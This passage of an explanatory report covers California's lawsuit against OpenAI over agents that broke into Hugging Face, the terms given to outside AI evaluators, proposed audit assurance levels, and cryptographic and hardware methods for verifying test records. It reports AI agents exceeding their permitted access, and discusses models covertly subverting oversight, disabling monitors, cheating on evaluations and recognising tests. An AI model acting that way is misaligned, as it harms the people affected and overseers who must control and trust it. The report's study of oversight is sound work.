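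The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53 would allow up to $1 million per violation, but the total under either law depends on how many violations the court counts.

Much of the complaint concerns information that the state couldn't get. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In reply to subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly sent some publicly available information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. The figure of 80 is higher than the number OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. It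 isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control and how many tests it ran.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

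The reply is partly persuasive because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless. But a problem shared by the whole industry doesn't excuse OpenAI if it told the public that it had the problem under control. OpenAI's published reports also don't answer the complaint that it withheld details of other incidents.

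The state built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A rival might conclude that publishing less is safer, and SB 53 would do little to prevent that, because an alarming incident can fall outside the law's definition of what a developer must report. A duty to report smaller failures would reduce the advantage of staying quiet.

The lawsuit may get the state closer to the test records than its subpoenas did. If the case goes forward, the state's lawyers can request documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce them. OpenAI can object that a request is too broad or ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential, but the judge would decide what it must hand over.

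## Who checks frontier AI claims, and how much do they see?

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued OpenAI over its safety testing, the company announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and tests from the inside. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a month earlier. These evaluators will see many more test records than any American state routinely receives. But each company picked its own evaluators and has some control over what they may see and publish.

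### Testing from a distance

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments relied on public information and on products anyone could use. When developers gave assessors more access, they did so through one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what such a contract could involve. METR accessed the model through an API. OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also sent a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published findings. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers can't tell whether the approval changed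 anything.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied more on documents. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version of the report with five passages omitted from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material is enough to judge whether a company's conclusions follow from its factual statements, but it is much less help in detecting whether one of those statements is wrong.

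Government testers have had trouble too. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own red-teaming confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified severe hacking jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute had the expertise to check the fix but had to leave the final confirmation to OpenAI.

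### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. The plan became more ambitious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

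In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced the agreements that followed. The table gives their main terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models and saved versions from training, relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
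| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model from that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, documents from the company's safety case |
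| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are unusually clear requirements for frontier AI, because an assessor can say what would count against each one. For example, a single log of a model disabling its monitor during internal use would disprove the third claim.

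A clean result would prove much less, partly because the search is limited. Apollo can look only at the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If the agreed period ran from March to June, even a perfect search couldn't rule out misbehavior in July.

METR's agreement gives it the most direct access to the raw evidence. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and METR can read transcripts of those attempts and run saved versions of the model. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches.

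That freedom matters because serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run produces a million transcripts and 50 of them show something alarming. An evaluator who read 2,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. The monitoring records help by identifying transcripts that OpenAI's software flagged, but METR has to run its own searches to find anything the software missed.

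The agreement covers only one run, though. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement covered less than that. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

Transluce will have six weeks to check whether the tests are sound. An outside check is sensible, since OpenAI found many faulty tasks in the coding benchmarks it once relied on. The two organisations also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

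Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to fix problems, though it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This work may well make models safer, but if OpenAI directs it, it counts as first-party assessment under ISO/IEC's definition, even if the press release describes it differently.

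The four examine models, tests and monitors. thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. California law requires developers to follow their safety frameworks, but the claim that a developer has done so still rests on its own assessment. An audit like those Illinois will require from 2028 would cover that claim.

### What OpenAI lets assessors publish

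Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Readers will therefore get an independent opinion, but they may not be able to check it.

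A stricter rule applies to what employees say in conversation. Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, an engineer might tell an assessor that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in May. If the logs are within the agreed scope, Apollo can check them and report what it finds. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the report. The public would then know that information was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been off for two weeks.

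There is a reasonable argument for the rule, since engineers misremember things and a rumour printed in an independent report would look like a finding. But the rule is much easier to defend if assessors can follow up on what they hear, and these assessors often can't do so freely. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports.

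Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company issued in September. Such a delay is normal in computer security, because publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed helps attackers. It makes sense for a jailbreak that still works, but less so for a finding about the past, such as a test the company skipped, which nobody can exploit and the company can't undo.

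### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

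Other evaluators get less. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. For now, the specialists on one of the gravest risks need the company's permission to report what they find. Anthropic could use narrow redactions, as it already does with METR, to withhold dangerous details without having a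 veto over the whole review.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. People who rely on third-party certificates likewise have to trust an assessor who has seen material they haven't.

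Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The access is comparable, but METR's position is weaker because it is at Anthropic by invitation. A bank can't ask its inspectors to leave, since they work for an authority with legal powers.

These terms also took some negotiation. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators say where access was limited.

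Companies have some reason to fear leaks. An evaluator with employee-like access gives attackers another place to steal a company's secrets from. The evaluator METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

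Most critics of OpenAI's agreements measure them against Altman's promise, and by that standard OpenAI does badly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that nobody had access to Slack, the staff messaging tool. Someone without Slack who may speak only to approved colleagues has less access than an ordinary employee.

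The loss of casual contact matters because formal documents record what a company decided, while messages between colleagues are more likely to show who objected or that a warning went unread over a weekend. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can point out questions an outsider has failed to ask.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the restrictions agrees with what other outlets and Apollo itself have published.

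Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also see the agreements as a retreat, and say their structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had promised far more. The three have an obvious grievance, but they also know the company from the inside. According to thezvi, OpenAI apparently dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward.

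OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also published its protocols, which cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

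The reply is partly fair. No law required OpenAI to do this, and METR's transcripts are better evidence than nearly anything outsiders had seen before. Publishing the terms also helps readers judge how much to discount the findings. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap, because Anthropic had no standard to follow a month earlier either and still gave METR most of what Altman had promised.

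### When access isn't enough

An evaluator can have on-site access and still come away with little evidence. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit first had two days on site, and two later invitations brought the total to six, Mother Jones reports. METR reported in August that the agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three had divided these among themselves and read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per item.

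The three-person team had generous access to the logs but couldn't read them at that speed, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work it could only partly check. The team warned in its report that the agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One member, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

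More time and more people would help. Apollo's six assessors will have four months, a large improvement on six days. But even with a million transcripts, an evaluator can't tell whether a company followed its rules unless they are written clearly enough to compare with what happened. Nor can the evaluator learn from transcripts why the company released a model, which may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting.

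Even a long site visit can also miss the period an assessor needs to check. An assessor who arrives in November can watch how staff handle alarms that month, but by then staff know that outsiders are in the building. PIP's auditors had a cruder version of this problem because they announced every visit to the implant factory. Old logs, if the company has kept them, are more informative because nobody wrote them with an assessor in mind.

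### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a frontier AI audit deserves. They define such an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, with secure access to non-public information.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
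|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | Conclusions that also take in risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Conclusions about the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
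| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to test the company's honesty | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company to tell the truth. A first-level auditor visiting PIP might have checked its files on medical gel and found them in order. Only the fourth level is meant to catch a company that has prepared its records to deceive. The statement "an independent auditor reviewed the model" could refer to any level, but most readers would probably imagine one closer to the fourth than the first.

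For a higher assurance level, auditors need wider as well as deeper access. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with access in proportion to the audit's scope and the assurance sought. They want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, as happened in the Hugging Face attack six months after they published.

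The OpenAI agreements rate unevenly on this scale. METR's access to the transcripts of one training run is deep enough for AAL-2 or better, but a report on one run can't support a conclusion about the company. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 because it covers risks, incidents and practices, and lets the team independently check what people tell it. These placements are rough because none of the evaluators has claimed a level.

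The proposal also requires auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion lapses automatically if any condition fails. For example, an audit might conclude that a filter stops known jailbreaks as long as the developer keeps the same filter and underlying model. If the developer replaces the filter, nobody should cite that conclusion afterward.

The four levels are still a proposal. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if developers adopted it, though contributors don't necessarily agree with every claim. Several of the recommendations would also constrain auditors, by requiring them to disclose their financial ties and imposing cooling-off periods on staff who move between auditing and industry.

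Conventional certifiers are focusing on AI products rather than the development of models. The schemes that BSI, the British standards body, introduced in October 2026 assess finished applications and the way companies manage product risk. A hospital choosing software might find such a certificate more useful than a report on a training run, because it covers the product the hospital will buy. But the certificate can't replace checks on model development, because an application may work well even though its developer has lost control of an experimental model.

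### Choosing and paying the checker

An evaluator can depend on a developer that doesn't pay it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. It had ample other funding in 2026, when it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and the developer can refuse access the next time.

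METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download the models' weights. OpenAI's training records aren't public, so evaluators need the company's permission to see them. Depending on companies for access hasn't stopped METR from publishing awkward findings about its partners, including its doubts about Anthropic's alignment assessment. A smaller evaluator with one large partner might find it harder to publish such findings.

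In California, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register, sets rules for their independence and requires reports to be kept for ten years. SB 813 has the state designate independent verification organisations and offers a legal benefit to developers that use them. This arrangement would give private verifiers a status similar to that of Europe's notified bodies.

Fathom, a non-profit, argues for licensing private verifiers in this way, which would let the state set the goals without having to employ every specialist itself. Governments often lack the technical staff, and private bodies can change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A legal benefit would also give developers a reason to submit to checks they could otherwise refuse.

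Keller Scholl has replied with the example of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The US government had officially recognised the largest agencies, and financial rules relied on their ratings, but being licensed in this way didn't stop them from being too generous to the clients who paid them.

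How the agencies were paid doesn't explain everything that went wrong, since they also badly misjudged the housing market. But the same arrangement could cause trouble in AI. If a favourable report brings a legal benefit and the developer can choose among several licensed verifiers, it has good reason to pick the most lenient one. Verifiers then have reason to be lenient to avoid losing clients. The legal benefit that attracts developers also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them, so a law like SB 813 needs strong independence rules more than a purely voluntary scheme does.

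Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and say that ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence need urgent study. There are several candidates:

- Developers could pay into a common fund, from which someone else assigns and pays the auditor. This was part of the package that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat.
- Insurers could pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it believes a false report, so it has a good reason to want a true one. But no insurer could cover the worst harms people fear from AI, and it may care little about losses beyond the limit of its policy.
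- The government could pay from taxes. That breaks the link completely, but ties the auditor's budget to politics.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards the government approves, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would oversee AI auditors much as accreditation bodies oversee testing laboratories, but it would specialise in AI. It would also give honest auditors some protection, because a company that complained about strictness would have to persuade someone other than the auditor it was paying.

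Random assignment is the simplest way to stop a company from choosing its checker, but it needs a large pool of checkers. Gujarat had enough environmental auditors, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model's training run. If only two teams are qualified and one already works for the developer, only one is left to assign, so the choice can't be random.

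## How can test records be checked without being published?

A developer can let outsiders check its test records without publishing them. The simplest way is to have someone read a few transcripts on the developer's premises, and the most elaborate is to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. Each method catches different errors and frauds, so a checker first needs to know what could be wrong with a record.

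### Why records stay private

Published test questions leak into training data, and models that have seen them score higher than they otherwise would. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models it examined, and other work in which the score inflation grew with model size. Unpublished questions can also leak, because a tester who sends them through the developer's API reveals them in plain text and has to trust any promise not to log them.

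Developers have their own secrets, mainly the model's weights and the code that runs it. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Some of the model's answers would also be dangerous for anyone to have, such as the worst of the twelve that got through in the invented test of 400 hazardous requests.

These reasons apply to only part of the record. A developer could usually publish the model version, the number of runs and most of the settings, because they are no use to a poisoner and little use to a competitor.

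### What a complete record contains

A record of one evaluation needs at least the following items. Each would expose a common kind of misreporting.

| Item | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer tested a different version from the one it released |
| Settings, such as reasoning mode and attempts per question | The score is the best of several attempts, or comes from an unusually weak setting |
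| Tools, such as web search | The model lacked tools that real users have |
| Safeguards on or off | A filter did the refusing, and the developer credited the model |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | The questions were easy, or thousands of them were rewordings of a few |
| Full outputs | The model apologised and then answered anyway |
| Scores, grading rule and grader | Someone changed the pass mark or the rule after seeing the results |
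| Discarded runs, with reasons | The developer kept the run it liked best |

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist for reporting AI evaluations. The checklist covers whether testers also ran the evaluation on earlier versions and left out those results, and how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, the danger that unwelcome results go unreported. Discarded runs are the hardest item to check, because a deleted file leaves no trace in the files that remain.

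### Reading a random sample

An auditor with access to 10,000 transcripts doesn't have to read them all. The arithmetic is the same as for clean trials of a model. If a fraction f of the records is wrong, n random draws have only a 5% chance of missing every wrong one when:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

If 5% of the records are wrong, an auditor who draws 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record. If 1% are wrong, the auditor needs 299 draws for the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters when it is large, so 59 draws work as well for a million transcripts as for 10,000. A small test needs fewer draws. With 400 records, an auditor who never draws the same one twice needs 55 draws if 5% are wrong and 211 if 1% are wrong.

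A sample of 59 records is enough only if the auditor recognises every bad record on reading it. An auditor who misses half of them needs 119. The auditor also has to choose the sample, because a developer could leave out embarrassing transcripts.

The calculation fails if the developer decides which records exist. If it runs a test five times, keeps the best run and deletes the other four, every surviving record is genuine, so f is zero, and the auditor could read all of them without finding anything wrong. Trask and colleagues describe a known case in which a frontier developer tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had varied by chance along a bell curve, the top score would have been about two standard deviations too high on average.

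To find missing runs, an auditor needs evidence from outside the test files, such as bills or usage logs for computing time. If the logs show enough computing for five runs and the developer has records of only one, the developer needs to explain the difference. Similarly, PIP's certifier could have compared the company's purchases of medical gel with its sales of implants.

### Grading again, watching and repeating

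An auditor can also regrade the stored outputs with different graders or under a different rule. METR did this with its own records when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. Regrading doesn't require access to the model, and it catches both careless and generous grading. But it won't reveal whether someone edited a transcript or ran a different model, because the second grader has to take the outputs as given.

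A witness who watches the run can check more, including the settings, the number of attempts and whether anyone restarts the test after a bad start. But watching a computer reveals less than watching a fire test, because the screen can display one model's name while the server loads another. The witness also can't know how often the developer ran the same test the week before.

Repeating the test produces a fresh record, so the auditor no longer depends on the old one. The new outputs may not match the old ones word for word, even when nobody has cheated. Models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results can change with how the computer groups requests and the order in which it adds numbers. One different word then changes the text that follows. If the original record includes the hardware, software versions and grouping of requests,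 the auditor can get a closer match. Otherwise, the auditor compares scores.

Repeating a test is more informative with a held-out test set, which testers keep from developers and the public. One example is DualChem, Scale AI's set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so his team made sure that no model had seen these questions. A developer could report an excellent score on its own chemistry test for a model that does much worse on DualChem.

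That gap wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated, because the two kinds of test differ in difficulty. DualChem is designed around questions with ambiguous uses, whereas older benchmarks concentrate on explicitly harmful requests. The auditor could run several other models on both tests. If they all scored 20 points lower on DualChem, that would mean DualChem was harder, but if only one did, its developer's original score would look suspicious.

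Held-out questions also become less useful as they are used. Scale tested about 30 models, and if it used a developer's own service to test any of them, that developer's computers have already received all 600 questions. MLCommons, the consortium behind a safety benchmark called AILuminate, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed, but a prompt no longer meets that condition once it has been used in a test.

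### Fixing the results in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret document and prove later that it hasn't altered the document. For a test, this could work as follows:

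1. Before the test, the developer hashes its plan, including the model version, questions, grading rule and pass mark, and files the hash in a public registry.
2. After the test, it hashes every record and files one further hash that covers them all.
3. The auditor then picks records at random. The developer shows the auditor those records, and the auditor checks them against the filed hash.

The first step stops the developer from lowering the pass mark from 95% to 90% after a disappointing result. The second stops it from altering records once it knows which ones the auditor wants. *Evaluation Cards* lists hashes of unpublished plans among the mechanisms testers should report. If the secret is short, such as a single score, the developer should add random characters before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could hash every score from 0% to 100% and see which one matches.

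A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but a developer can hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one. A developer could also file ten plans and reveal only the one that went well, so the registry should show how many plans each developer has filed.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to the calculation inside a model. The provider hashes all the intermediate values that led to an answer, then reveals a random part of them for checking. Hashing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking about 12, whereas an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a whole calculation by Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. However, a spot check can miss a small alteration, and the revealed part includes some of the model's weights.

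### Running the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer burns a secret into the chip, and the chip uses a key derived from this secret to sign a hash of the software loaded in the enclave. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificates to find out whether the enclave is running the expected software.

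Once both sides have checked the attestation, the developer sends in its encrypted model and the tester sends in encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down. If the enclave works as intended, the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the weights.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves. Its attestation ties the test result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and goes into a public log. A user can later check that the model answering them is the one that got the score. The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they had to compress to fit the enclave.

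The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but its prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens make it about 48 times. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, so the attested score was for a somewhat weaker model.

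Newer GPUs can extend the enclave to their own memory, which removes most of that overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the restriction to a single GPU as a limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Frontier models need this because they are too large for a single GPU.

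Trask and colleagues report what they believe is the first test to keep both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's benchmark secret. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserve prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, on subjects including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts. The paper cites an overhead of less than 5%, a figure from the chip maker Nvidia that the team didn't measure itself.

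In theory, a tester who uses an enclave only has to trust the cloud provider and the chip maker not to conspire. AVERI had to trust Google much more than that, because Google made the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also accepted the arrangement although it couldn't have all of the code that ran the model inspected, because part of it was proprietary. Half of the paper's authors work for Google. The pilot still protected the questions better than Google's ordinary API would have, because a forgotten log file could no longer expose them.

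Researchers have also broken into several kinds of enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that receives the result first can withhold a bad one, so a public log would need to record the start of every test as well as every result. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations of this technology and production systems "substantial". According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the computing does.

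### Proving an answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to its model's weights. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that those weights produce that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and faking one would require breaking the cryptography.

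The early systems were far too slow for real models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) generated proofs for answers from several kinds of model, but their language model had only 250,000 parameters. Each token needed its own proof, which took about 46 minutes. Proving 400 answers of 200 tokens each would take one machine seven years, although several machines could share the work.

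Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One, Anthropic's FlashProve, works with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

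Solberg's system, Sable, takes 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving 400 such sequences would take one GPU about ten hours and cost roughly $26, which any frontier developer could afford.

| Prototype | Model tested | Cost | What the checker must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | The cryptography, and slight rounding of the model |
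| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times a GPU's price per token | Amazon's hardware |
| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5% extra computing, not measured in the pilot | The chip makers, Google's cloud and some unseen Google code |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time | The cryptography, and a whole-number version of the model |
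| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the usual computing time | The cryptography, and a whole-number version of the model |

FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's rounded decimals with whole numbers, because a proof needs arithmetic that always gives exactly the same result. This changes the model slightly. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies from Llama 4 Maverick matched the top choice of FlashProve's version at every position. If a developer tested the whole-number version but sold the ordinary one, its proofs would apply to a slightly different model from the one customers used. It could avoid this by selling the whole-number version, if customers accepted a small loss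 of quality.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. By default it checks only one token of the reply, although it can check every token under a looser rule. It hides the weights but not the model's design. Sable covers the whole reply, up to 16,384 tokens in Solberg's tests, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's secret weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

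Neither system proves a test score on its own. South and colleagues describe two ways to get from answers to a score. The developer can hand over all the proofs and let the checker add up the results, or make a further proof that the total is correct and keep the individual answers secret. The second way works for multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can mark. If a biologist decided which answers were dangerous, no proof could cover her judgement, and someone would have to rescore a sample.

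South and colleagues suggest that a developer could give its model's answers first and prove one only when someone challenges it. If the developer had already filed a hash of all the answers, an auditor could demand proofs for 59 of them, chosen at random. The auditor would then have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had used another model for 5% of the answers. At Sable's speed, the 59 proofs would take about an hour and a half.

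The same proofs could show whether the model on sale is the one that evaluators tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verification, describes this use as technically feasible and commercially attractive, because a developer would also want to know if an insider or attacker had tampered with its model. Anthropic expects its work on proofs to lead to tools for auditors and regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

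### A true record of the wrong test

All these methods check whether someone ran a test as reported, not whether it was the right test. South and colleagues say of their own proofs that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could prove that its model refused 388 of 400 hazardous requests, and the proof would be just as valid if the testers had asked about the wrong chemicals or the model had recognised the test. Volkswagen's cars did recognise their laboratory tests, and a secure enclave would still have attested to the readings because they were real.
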